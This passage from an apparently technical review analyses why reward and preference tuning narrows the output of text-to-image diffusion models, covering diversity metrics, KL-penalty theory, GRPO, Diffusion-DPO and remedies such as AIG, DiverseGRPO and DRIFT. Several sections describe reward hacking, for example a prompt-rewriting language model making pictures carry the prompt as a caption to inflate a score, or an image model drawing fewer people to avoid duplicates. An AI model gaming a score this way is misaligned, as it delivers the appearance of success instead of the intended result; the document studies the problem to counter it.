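Measuring a single attribute avoids much of this ambiguity. Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied generators that draw the same face several times in one group picture. Their software finds every face and uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to turn it into an embedding. Two faces count as duplicates if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is at least 0.5. The researchers report two scores:

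- Unique face accuracy is the share of pictures that contain no duplicates.
- Global identity spread is the number of different faces over all pictures, divided by the number of people that the prompts asked for.

In a test of the measures, 25 participants saw 22 pairs of pictures and chose the picture in each pair with less similar faces. One picture came from the generator Flux and the other from a version tuned to draw distinct faces. The correlation with people's choices was 1.0 for unique face accuracy and 0.91 for the average similarity between faces.

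These correlations are much better than the Vendi score's 65%, but the task was also much easier. On the researchers' own test prompts, 98.6% of the tuned model's pictures had no duplicates, compared with 48.2% for Flux. Most pairs probably differed obviously, like the DeepMind comparisons with a wide gap in counts. The test is good evidence that the measure detects duplicates, but not that it can rank two nearly equal models.

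Participants in the user study judged faces within one picture, so the study didn't test whether faces recur from one picture to the next. Diversity between seeds depends on that recurrence, which global identity spread measures. The spread score also reflects both how varied the faces are and whether the model draws the requested number of people. If prompts ask for 20 people and a model draws 16, all different, it scores 80% even though no face repeats.

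### Scores used as training rewards

The face study also shows what can happen when developers train a model to raise a diversity score. Borse and colleagues tuned Krea, a specialised version of Flux, with one reward after another. All figures are percentages.

| Rewards used | Correct number of people | Unique face accuracy | Global identity spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.6 | 45.8 | 50.6 |
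| Different faces within a picture | 66.2 | 78.6 | 50.8 |
| The same, plus different faces across pictures | 67.3 | 80.2 | 72.5 |
| The same, plus the correct number of people | 81.1 | 83.2 | 68.3 |

Rewarding different faces within a picture greatly reduced duplicates in each picture, but the total range of faces hardly grew because the same faces recurred across pictures. The model also drew fewer people, in one example five instead of seven, which makes duplicates easier to avoid. Even with a reward for drawing the correct number of people, some pictures had faces arranged in an unnatural grid, so the researchers added a score for image quality to prevent this.

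Khanuja and colleagues found similar problems. When they rewarded a language model only for the requested kind of diversity, the diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but prompt match fell from 0.865 to 0.228 on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty for poor prompt match brought prompt match back to 0.857, but the model then wrote prompts averaging 123 words, which added changes that nobody had requested. After a further penalty for length, its prompts sometimes specified that the original prompt should appear as a caption inside the picture, which raised the prompt-match score but made the pictures worse. Adding a fourth term to the reward, based on predicted human preference, corrected this.

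In both cases the training exploited differences between the score and what the researchers wanted. After a model is trained on a score, a high value on that score is no longer independent evidence of variety. This applies to ArcFace in the face study, because the same embedding supplied the reward and the main results. The user study was small, but it is valuable because people who knew nothing about the embedding also saw more distinct faces.

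Checking results with a different automatic measure is weaker evidence than asking people to rate the images. Borse and colleagues trained with version 3 of HPS, a network that predicts human preference, and reported image quality with version 2. This is better than using the same version twice, but the two versions may share weaknesses. The evidence for T-DIG is stronger because its DINO and DreamSim scores rose along with the score used as its reward, and people rated its sets of images as more varied.

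## Why reward tuning narrows what a model produces

Developers usually score one image at a time during reward tuning, so the scores don't measure variety. Many therefore add a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to the base model. The balance between reward and penalty determines how much variety remains, and a short calculation gives the exact amount for an idealised model.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

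For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x, p(x) the same probability for the tuned model, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) ).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the reverse KL divergence, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best p in four steps:

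1. Add the term λ(Σ p(x) − 1), because the probabilities must add up to 1.
2. Differentiate with respect to p(x) and set the result to zero: r(x) − β( log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1 ) + λ = 0.
3. Solve for the logarithm: log p(x) = log p₀(x) + r(x)/β + c, where c is the same for every image.
4. Take the exponential and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The result is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

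where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all images. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues reach the same formula by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from p to p*. In this form it is clear that p* is the target that training moves towards.

Z cancels when one compares two images, a and b:

p*(a) / p*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

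*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this ratio that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. It also concludes that if two images have equal rewards, tuning keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β.

Reward tuning often includes a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the base model. As β approaches zero, the probability of any lower-scoring image, divided by that of the best one, also approaches zero. In the limit, the model produces only the image with the highest reward, as long as there is only one such image and the base model can produce it.

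### Two modes with nearly equal rewards

Suppose the base model produces two modes equally often. Every image in the first mode has a reward of 1.0 and every image in the second has a reward of 0.9, a difference no viewer would care about. The formula gives the following results.

| Penalty strength β | Share of each mode | Effective number of modes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 / 50 | 2.00 | 0.950 |
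| 1 | 52.5 / 47.5 | 2.00 | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 73 / 27 | 1.79 | 0.973 |
| 0.05 | 88 / 12 | 1.44 | 0.988 |
| 0.02 | 99.3 / 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.999 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the average reward by less than 0.03 but almost removes the second mode. The same formula applies to the teacup example from the first section. If the reward is the average human rating, which is 8.2 for views from above and 8.0 for side views, a β of about 0.068 turns an even split into 95% views from above and 5% side views.

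Only the ratio of reward to the penalty weight β matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. β values are therefore hard to compare between studies. The best β also depends on the model. With the same preference score as the reward, Jena and colleagues got good images from Stable Diffusion XL at a β of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

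The formula also preserves existing imbalances. A mode that makes up 5% of the base model's images stays at 5% if its reward equals that of the other 95%. To become as common as the rest combined, it would need a reward higher by β · log 19, or 0.29 at β = 0.1.

### How modes disappear during training

The formula gives the best end point but not the path towards it. In the *DiverseGRPO* paper, Liu, Huang and colleagues describe the path with the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

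dw_k/dt = w_k ( r̄_k − r̄ ).

Here w_k is the share of mode k, r̄_k is the average reward of its images, and r̄ is the average over all modes. Modes with above-average reward grow and the rest shrink. As the weaker modes disappear, r̄ rises, so a mode that was above average can later fall below it. In the end only the mode with the highest average reward is left.

The equation contains no KL penalty. If each mode's average reward stays fixed, its solution is

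w_k(t) = w_k(0) · exp( r̄_k t ) / Z(t),

with Z(t) again making the shares add up to 1. This is the earlier formula with β = 1/t. The two modes in the table reach 73/27 at time 10 and 99.3/0.7 at time 50. Under this equation, training for longer without a penalty has the same effect as weakening the penalty, and stopping early works like a stronger one.

Mode averages don't stay fixed in practice, because training also favours the better images within each mode. In the limit of the exact formula, the mode that contains the single best image wins, even if another mode has a higher average.

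Liu, Huang and colleagues state the replicator equation without deriving it from a training method. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, do derive a rule, for a simple model that has one adjustable number per outcome:

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. Because each a is multiplied by p, outcomes that are already common get larger updates. Suppose modes A, B and C start at 40%, 30% and 30%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The replicator equation removes C and keeps A and B at 4 to 3. Under the rule derived by Sinha and colleagues, A has about 71% and B 28% by the time C has fallen to 1%, although A and B are equally good.

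Sinha and colleagues describe the leading outcome's growth as exponential, but their equation doesn't always produce exponential growth. In the two-mode example, the losing mode gets smaller updates as it becomes rarer. Going from 50/50 to 99.3/0.7 takes about 36 times as long as going from 50/50 to 73/27, compared with five times under the replicator equation. They tested their theory on a grid task, language models and molecule generators. A real image generator follows neither equation exactly, because all of its modes depend on the same network weights.

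Some training methods also magnify small differences in reward. Both papers by Liu and colleagues study GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates a group of images for each prompt and replaces each reward with

A_i = ( r_i − mean ) / (standard deviation of the group).

If half of a group scores 1.0 and the other half 0.9, the values of A are +1 and −1. They would still be +1 and −1 if the rewards were 1.000 and 0.999. In real groups the rewards also vary within each mode, which weakens this effect.

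Training also uses only images that the current model generates. Liu, Li and colleagues split the update into a pull towards high reward and a penalty that pushes the model back towards the base model, and both are averages over those images. A mode with a 0.7% share appears in only about one in ten groups of 16 images. In the other nine, the penalty has no image from that mode to reinforce. Once the mode stops appearing, the penalty can no longer restore it. Training can therefore end with less variety than the formula for p* predicts.

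### Why the early denoising steps matter most

Jena and colleagues explain the role of the early steps with a simplified model in which the data are a few separate images. Adding noise turns each image into a cloud of noisy versions. Early on, when there is a lot of noise, the clouds overlap, so a noisy picture could still become any of several images. As the noise is removed, the clouds separate, and the remaining steps can only fill in details. If tuning steers every seed towards the same cloud at the start, the later steps can't produce the other images.

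Liu, Huang and colleagues attributed about 66% of the change in diversity in their experiment to the first third of the steps, which is consistent with this. They measured where variety arises during generation, but not how much of the variety lost in tuning was lost at those steps.

The usual KL penalty is weakest in exactly this part of the process. The KL divergence between the finished images of two generators has no simple formula, so developers add up a penalty over the denoising steps instead. Each step in GRPO training moves the image to a predicted mean and adds some random noise. The penalty for the step is

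‖m_θ − m_ref‖² / (2 σ_t² Δt), with σ_t² = a² · t / (1 − t),

where m_θ and m_ref are the means that the tuned and base models predict, Δt is the length of the step and a is a constant. Near the start, at t = 0.9, the value of σ_t² is 9a², and near the end, at t = 0.1, it is a²/9. The same shift in the mean therefore costs 81 times less at the earlier step. Statistically this is reasonable, since a shift is harder to detect under more noise, but early shifts can change the whole composition.

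Other versions distribute the penalty differently across steps. Jena and colleagues penalized a given change in the predicted noise equally at every step, but they object that even this is too indiscriminate, because it restricts improvements to detail as much as changes to composition. For this reason, several remedies in the next section act mainly on the early steps.

Reward tuning can change the early denoising steps even when the training signal is restricted to the last one. Jena and colleagues calculated gradients only through the last step, and their models still lost most of their variety when trained without a penalty. The likely reason is that the same network handles every step, so a change learned at the last step also affects the first.

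### Faulty rewards or maximisation itself

Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a method that backpropagates the reward gradient through the sampling process. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names to produce images that an aesthetic classifier would score more highly. The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced very similar high-reward pictures. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and say it "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". If they are right, a better reward would solve the problem.

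Jena and colleagues reject this explanation and argue that collapse follows from maximising expected reward, whatever the reward is. Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward r(x) over the model's images. Moving probability from any image to one with a higher reward raises that average, so it is highest when all the probability is on the highest-reward image.

The same argument explains why one remedy failed. Clark and colleagues switched off a random part of the reward network at each training step so that the generator couldn't exploit the quirks of one fixed network. Variety still collapsed, even when they switched off more than 95% of the network. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over these random versions gives another fixed reward function, which has its own highest-scoring image.

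Later work supports both sides. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes collapse to over-optimisation along the reward model's biases, which can produce a single style or widespread over-exposure. *GARDO* (2025) reports that applying the KL penalty to only the roughly 10% of images with the most uncertain rewards was enough. This suggests that errors in the reward cause much of the narrowing, but the result concerns reward hacking in general, and GARDO also uses a separate mechanism to encourage diversity. Liu, Li and colleagues hold that imperfect rewards contribute but that the training objective would narrow the output even without them.

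The teacup example supports Jena and colleagues on the main point. Its reward is the true average rating, with no errors to exploit, and a small β still removes most of the side views. If ignoring the rest of the set makes this reward deficient, then every reward that scores images one at a time is deficient too.

Faulty rewards affect which mode remains more than whether the output narrows. Jena and colleagues note that most preference models predict human choices with at most 65–70% accuracy. A reward gap of 0.1 between two modes may therefore be an error, but maximising the reward will still remove the lower-scoring mode.

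### Testing the assumptions

The proof by Jena and colleagues assumes that there is no penalty, that the model can represent any distribution, and that the reward has one maximum or a few separate ones.

Total collapse is the best solution only when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any β above zero, the optimum keeps some probability on everything the base model can produce. This is weak protection, since a mode with a 0.7% share still counts as present. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also finds that even a tiny penalty prevents total collapse, but that the model can come arbitrarily close to it as β shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of a weakly penalised objective is itself a collapsed distribution, so an algorithm that reaches it has worked correctly. They tested this on language and chemistry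 models. Image tuning often uses no KL penalty. DRaFT's objective has none, and Liu, Huang and colleagues left the penalty out of their baseline because it slowed the improvement in quality.

A real generator has a fixed network and may be unable to turn every seed into the same picture, but this limit does not always preserve variety. Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even when they trained only a small set of added weights. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that limited flexibility can make matters worse. It uses very simple sequence models and a reward that only separates valid outputs from invalid ones, which resembles a pure safety constraint. These models could not reach the ideal target. With a weak penalty, all eight runs moved towards fully valid output with almost no variety. Other settings of the same models were much closer to the target, but one of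 them produced valid output only 43% of the time on average.

With no penalty, the reward objective requires a model to collapse onto one image only if that image alone has the highest reward. If several images tie, the objective permits collapse, but any mixture of the tied images is also optimal, as Jena and colleagues acknowledge. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same for correct answers in mathematics. A model that produced a thousand images tied for the highest reward would score as well as one that always repeated one of them.

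Exact ties are unlikely, however, as *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues for language models. They should be rarer still when a neural network gives each image a score with many decimal places. In practice, the outcome depends on the size of the reward gap compared with β. If two modes start out equally common, the lower-scoring one keeps at least 10% of the images only if its reward is within about 2.2β of the other's, or about 0.044 at β = 0.02.

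## What has been measured after reward and preference tuning

In theory, reward tuning narrows a generator's output, but the theory doesn't say by how much in a real model. The most detailed before-and-after figures come from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion to produce images that score higher on a network that predicts human preference. Most of the models' diversity scores fell by roughly half.

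### Diversity before and after GRPO

The tuning method was GRPO, which replaces each image's reward with a score A that is positive for images above their group's average and negative for those below it. The groups had 8 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 24 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training then makes the denoising steps behind the above-average images more likely and those behind the rest less likely. For each step, the update maximises

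min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where ρ is the probability of the step under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Once ρ has moved past 1 ± ε in the desired direction, moving it further brings no gain. This keeps each update small.

The reward was PickScore, a network trained to predict which of two images people will choose for a prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the names of 45 common animals and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on longer descriptions of objects and scenes. They then generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts with every model, using the same seeds.

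| Measure | SD 1.5, base | SD 1.5, tuned | Change | SD 3.5, base | SD 3.5, tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim diversity | 0.748 | 0.380 | −49% | 0.647 | 0.376 | −42% |
| CLIP diversity | 0.268 | 0.111 | −59% | 0.213 | 0.097 | −54% |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.20 | −80% | 1.00 | 0.07 | −93% |
| Vendi score | 79.0 | 36.9 | −53% | 72.7 | 36.2 | −50% |
| Reward (scaled 0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.59 | | 0.17 | 0.74 | |

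The tuned models repeated the same breeds, poses and backgrounds from one seed to the next. Using HPSv2, another preference network, as the reward had a similar effect. Diversity scores fell by 43–71% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 33–93% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, depending on the measure.

The loss also occurred with another tuning method and with more than the 40 prompts. DDPO, an older reward-tuning method, lowered the DreamSim diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 47%. In a larger test of the PickScore models, GRPO lowered diversity by 45% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (100 prompts) and 44% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (200 prompts).

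### How much each score shows

The DreamSim and CLIP scores are the best evidence here about within-prompt diversity, because Liu, Li and colleagues calculated them for each prompt separately and then averaged. Both scores use squared distances between embeddings. The 49% fall for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.748 to 0.380, is therefore equivalent to a 29% fall in the root-mean-square distance between two images, since √(0.380 / 0.748) is 0.71. The 49% figure is not comparable with results based on unsquared distances.

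Recall needs more caution because the base model's images are the reference set, so the base model scores 1 by construction. A second batch from the base model with new seeds would probably score below 1, and that score would be a fairer baseline. Recall also falls when the style changes, and preference tuning is meant to change the style. The 80% and 93% figures therefore probably overstate the loss of variety.

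The Vendi scores must come from pooling images across several prompts, because the 40 images for a single prompt could not score above 40, and the base models score 79 and 73. A model that repeated one picture for each of the 40 prompts could still score up to 40 on the pooled set. The tuned models' scores of about 36 therefore don't show how much variety is left within each prompt. Part of the drop could also come from a shared style that makes different animals look more alike.

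Sampling noise can't explain the drops in DreamSim diversity, which are 0.27 and 0.37, because the reported standard deviations are only about 0.01. Those standard deviations may not cover variation between training runs, since the training settings list a single random seed.

### Reading a reward-diversity curve

Reward and diversity scores measured at the end of training depend on when training stopped. Plotting these scores for checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) avoids this problem. With reward on the horizontal axis and diversity on the vertical axis, the base model usually starts at the upper left, and training moves it down and to the right. A better method has a curve that stays higher as reward increases.

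Suppose two methods start from the same base model and produce these invented results:

| Reward | Diversity, method X | Diversity, method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At a reward of 0.5, method Y is 9% more diverse than method X, and at 0.7 it is 25% more diverse. When diversity has fallen to 0.55, method X has a reward of 0.5 and method Y has a reward of about 0.6, interpolated between its points. Comparing method X after a short run (reward 0.3, diversity 0.70) with method Y after a long one (reward 0.7, diversity 0.50) would wrongly suggest that X preserves diversity better.

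One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. The next table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, including several remedies for lost diversity.

| Model | Reward | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
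| Base model with CADS | 0.23 | 0.781 | 0.290 | 0.66 | 83.2 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.415 | 0.110 | 0.29 | 43.7 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.457 | 0.126 | 0.27 | 42.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.450 | 0.124 | 0.27 | 41.4 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.570 | 0.143 | 0.30 | 44.9 |

GARDO dominates plain GRPO because it has higher reward and higher DreamSim diversity. The KL penalty gives more DreamSim diversity but less reward than plain GRPO, so neither dominates. DRIFT, which Liu, Li and colleagues propose, dominates every other tuned model in the table but not the base model.

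According to the paper's abstract, DRIFT increases diversity by between 4% and 81% "at matched alignment", meaning at equal reward. But in the results table, the same percentages are averages over methods whose rewards were well below DRIFT's, so they aren't measurements at equal reward. The difference in reward probably doesn't favour DRIFT, since diversity tends to fall as reward rises, and an earlier DRIFT checkpoint with the same reward as the other methods would probably be even more diverse.

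The reward axis often shows the score that training maximised, so it isn't independent evidence of better pictures. The reward and diversity axes may also use different prompts. Jena and colleagues measured reward on large public prompt lists but diversity on 40 hand-picked prompts.

### Sampling with CADS

CADS, the Condition-Annealed Diffusion Sampler, adds strong noise to the prompt's embedding in the early denoising steps and gradually removes the noise, without changing the model's weights. The network therefore has only a vague version of the prompt while the composition forms. On the base model, CADS raised DreamSim diversity by 4% and the Vendi score by 5%, but its recall was only 0.66. Its images were more spread out even though they didn't cover about a third of the base model's images, so low recall alone can't prove a loss of variety.

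The reward is slightly lower because a noisier prompt gives the network less to follow. CADS is most useful here as a reference point for an untuned model. Noise at sampling time may do little for a model that has already lost its modes. Liu, Li and colleagues saw no noticeable gain in diversity when they added mild noise to a tuned model's prompt embeddings only at test time, but adding the same noise during training did help.

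### Pairwise LPIPS during training

Few of these studies use LPIPS to measure diversity. An exception is *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (December 2025), which tracks both pairwise LPIPS and the average DreamSim distance as the reward rises. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned with three random seeds, and the reward was either HPSv2 or a network that predicts how beautiful an image will seem to people.

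DRaFT and ReFL, two methods that send the reward's gradient back into the generator, reached high beauty scores, but the images became sharply less diverse and matched their prompts less closely. DDPO, which doesn't use that gradient, never reached a comparable beauty score. If it kept more variety, that could be because it had changed the model less.

The paper's own method, SQDF, kept more diversity at high rewards. At each denoising step it predicts the finished image, calculates the reward of that prediction, and charges a KL penalty for departing from the base model. Its loss is

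L = −γ^{t−1} · r(x̂₀) + α · KL.

Here x̂₀ is the predicted image, α is the strength of the penalty, t is the number of denoising steps left, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 0.95 and 50 steps, for example, the reward counts 8% as much at the first step as at the last, while the penalty keeps its full weight. SQDF also stores earlier images and trains on them again, so rare ones can still influence the model after it has stopped producing them.

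The stated reason for the discount is that early steps have little influence on the final image and give unreliable predictions. The claim about influence seems to conflict with the finding that early steps account for most of a generator's variety. The conflict is smaller if "influence" refers to quality, because early steps determine the composition and later ones the finish. The discount makes the penalty relatively stronger in the early steps, where diversity is most at risk.

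### Tuning directly on people's choices

Preference tuning doesn't need a separate reward network. The standard method, Diffusion-DPO (direct preference optimisation), uses pairs of images in which people preferred one, the winner, to the other, the loser. It adds noise to both images and measures how badly the network predicts that noise. If e_w and e_l are the tuned model's errors on the winner and the loser, and b_w and b_l are the base model's, the loss is

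L = −log σ( −k · [ (e_w − b_w) − (e_l − b_l) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z}) and k sets the strength. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on winners relative to losers.

A weakness of this relative comparison is that the loss can fall even when tuning makes the model worse at both images. Suppose both of the base model's errors are 0.10 and k is 100. If tuning lowers the winner's error to 0.09 and raises the loser's to 0.12, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. It falls by the same amount if the errors instead rise to 0.11 and 0.14.

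Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that Diffusion-DPO gradually reduces both quality and diversity because it treats two kinds of error alike. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Errors along the surface turn one plausible picture into another, while errors that move off it produce distortions.

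One experiment used a small diffusion model trained on points on a circle in 32 dimensions. In each training pair, the point from the right half of the circle was preferred to the one from the left half. Diffusion-DPO and two related methods moved points to the right but also moved many off the circle. These stray points can raise a distance-based diversity score even though they are the equivalent of distorted images.

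The circle also shows that some narrowing follows from the preference itself. If a model learned the preference perfectly and spread its points evenly over the right half, the average squared distance between two points would still fall by about 41%.

The proposed remedy, APO, penalises errors more heavily in the directions where the base model's noise prediction changes fastest, which tend to point off the surface. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, APO won more than 60% of comparisons with other methods on average, and Wang, Wang and colleagues report that it preserved diversity throughout training.

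The earlier results from Sun and colleagues suggest that preference tuning reduces variety less than reward tuning does. In their test with the standard penalty, the average CLIP distance between images fell by about a fifth, compared with more than half after GRPO. However, the studies used different prompts and training lengths. A fair test would tune the same base model both ways and compare the results at equal reward.

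### KL penalties and weaker updates

In the comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues, the KL penalty recovered only about a tenth of the DreamSim diversity that plain GRPO had lost, on both versions of Stable Diffusion with PickScore. This result is for a single penalty strength, β = 0.001. A stronger penalty would probably have preserved more diversity but reduced the reward more.

Finding the right strength takes a lot of compute. Jena and colleagues tested eight strengths from 0.1 to 50, each in a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours, which adds up to 256 GPU-hours for one generator and one reward.

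A cheaper alternative is to weaken the tuning afterwards. Developers often store it as a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), so they can multiply these weights by a number s between 0 and 1:

θ = θ_base + s · θ_added.

Jena and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, applying only a fraction s of the weight change from tuning has the same effect as training with a penalty on the distance from the base weights. If the penalty has strength a, then s = 1 / (1 + a), so a penalty of strength 1 corresponds to using half of the change. A user can try many values of s without retraining. But like a uniform KL penalty, a smaller s weakens the tuning at every denoising step, including the late ones.

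### Using the base model for the early steps

Annealed importance guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues propose, avoids this by running both models. At each denoising step the sampler combines their outputs:

output = g(t) · base model + (1 − g(t)) · tuned model.

The base model's weight, g(t), falls from 1 to 0 during sampling, so the base model determines the composition and the tuned model finishes the picture in the preferred style. Users can adjust how quickly g falls without retraining, but the sampler has to run both networks whenever g is between 0 and 1.

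Jena and colleagues compared AIG with KL penalties and scaled-down weights on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL. They trained both generators with DRaFT, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward, and drew a curve for each remedy by varying its strength. AIG had the best curve for both generators with PickScore, and a smaller lead with HPSv2. Scaled-down weights tended to do better than KL penalties with PickScore, but worse with HPSv2.

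These curves measure diversity by how closely the images match the base model's distribution. This measure favors AIG because the base model handles AIG's early steps, so the user study is important additional evidence. Its 36 participants saw nine images from AIG next to nine from the DRaFT model without any penalty, all for the same prompt, and compared the two sets for diversity, quality and prompt match. They cast more than 1,500 votes.

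AIG won clearly on diversity and quality and did no worse on prompt match. The results changed little when Jena and colleagues gave every participant equal weight, so a few frequent voters didn't decide the outcome. However, AIG was compared with a model that had severe mode collapse, so the study confirms that people can see the recovered variety, but not that they prefer AIG to a well-chosen KL penalty.

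AIG also assumes that every composition the base model produces has an attractive version nearby. This is reasonable for style, but if the prompt asks for three cats and the base model has already laid out two, the tuned model may take over too late to add a third. Consistent with this, Jena and colleagues found that quality improved a lot but prompt match improved little.

Hierarchical reward fine-tuning (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) applies a similar idea during training. According to Liu, Li and colleagues, it preserves high-level variety by tuning only low-level features in the later denoising steps. Limiting the training signal to late steps may not be enough by itself, since Jena and colleagues trained DRaFT models through only the last step and they still collapsed.

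### Cluster bonuses and early-step penalties

DiverseGRPO changes the reward so that rare images earn more. Liu, Huang and colleagues calculate the DreamSim distances within each group of images and sort the images into clusters. An image in a cluster of n images, from a group of N, then receives the total reward

R = Q + 0.7 · √(N / n),

where Q is its ordinary preference score. If 12 of 16 teacups appear from above and 4 from the side, the bonus is 0.81 for each view from above and 1.40 for each side view.

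In one training run, a single side view of an elephant appeared at step 720. The bonus for its small cluster kept side views in the model's output later in training. One weakness of the method is that the clustering program returns the requested number of clusters even if all 16 teacups are nearly identical. The bonus may then reward a trivial difference.

DiverseGRPO also replaces the usual KL penalty, which is weakest in the early steps. The new penalty is half the squared difference between the tuned and base models' predictions, not divided by the amount of noise. It applies only in the first four steps, out of ten in training for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and six for Flux.

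| Generator and reward | DreamSim diversity, GRPO | DreamSim diversity, DiverseGRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 19% |
| Flux.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 14% |

Liu, Huang and colleagues report that DiverseGRPO increased diversity by 13–18% at matched quality. PickScore and two other preference scores were equal or slightly higher with DiverseGRPO. Each part of the method helped by itself, and the combination worked best.

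These results compare two tuned models, so they don't show how much of the base model's variety DiverseGRPO kept. The comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues does include the base model. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore, they measured a DreamSim diversity of 0.376 for GRPO, 0.440 for DiverseGRPO and 0.647 for the base model. The gain over GRPO is 17%, in line with the original result, but DiverseGRPO is still 32% less diverse than the base model. (The absolute values in the two papers aren't comparable.)

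### Diversity rewards

DRIFT gives each image a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. The bonus has a fixed limit, which discourages the model from making strange images just to be different.

A simplified example shows why this can prevent collapse. Suppose images in mode A have a reward of 1.0 and images in mode B 0.9, with distance 1 between the modes and 0 within them. The bonus has a weight of 0.5. If a share p of a large group is in mode A, the total rewards are

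A: 1.0 + 0.5 · (1 − p)

B: 0.9 + 0.5 · p.

The two modes receive equal reward at p = 0.6. Above that share, images in mode B receive more, so training pushes the model back towards a 60/40 split. Without the bonus or any other restraint, mode B would disappear.

The example also conflicts with the paper's theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged. If that were true, the optimal model would still be collapsed. The standard result behind the theorem requires the bonus potential to be zero at the end of each run, but in DRIFT the final potential equals the finished image's diversity. The measured gains don't depend on the theorem.

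DRIFT adds two further techniques:

- **Selecting similar images.** The program generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half. This sounds like a way to reduce variety, but it removes images with unusual rewards. In a group of eight where one image scores 1 and the rest 0, GRPO gives the odd one a weight of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so a single image dominates the update. With 16 candidates per prompt, training on eight selected images gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.582, compared with 0.468 for training on all 16. The selection made training 28% slower.
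- **Noisy prompts.** As in CADS, noise disturbs the prompt's embedding in the early steps, but during training. Diversity rose by 3–15%, depending on the measure.

In the earlier table, DRIFT recovers 52% of the DreamSim diversity that GRPO lost, but only 20% of the CLIP diversity, 19% of the Vendi score and 12% of the recall. DRIFT was trained to raise DreamSim diversity, and CLIP diversity isn't fully independent evidence because DreamSim is partly built from CLIP. The improvement is probably real, but the 52% figure likely overstates it.

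It is also unclear which version of DRIFT the table shows. The gains over GRPO in the table are identical to those reported for the diversity bonus alone in a separate test of DRIFT's components. In that test, the full method is reported to increase DreamSim diversity by 84% and reward by 127%. A 127% increase on GRPO's reward of 0.59 would give about 1.35 on a scale that ends at 1, so the test must have used a different baseline or scale for the full method.

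### What the rewards train for

None of the rewards in these studies measures safety, so the losses of diversity don't estimate how much diversity safety tuning removes. PickScore and HPSv2 predict which image people will prefer for a prompt, and the beauty score doesn't depend on the prompt. Tuning doesn't always improve how well images match their prompts. Jena and colleagues found that their DRaFT models matched prompts less well than the base models by CLIPScore. They also noticed that the tuned models produced cartoon-like pictures for prompts that asked for a photo.

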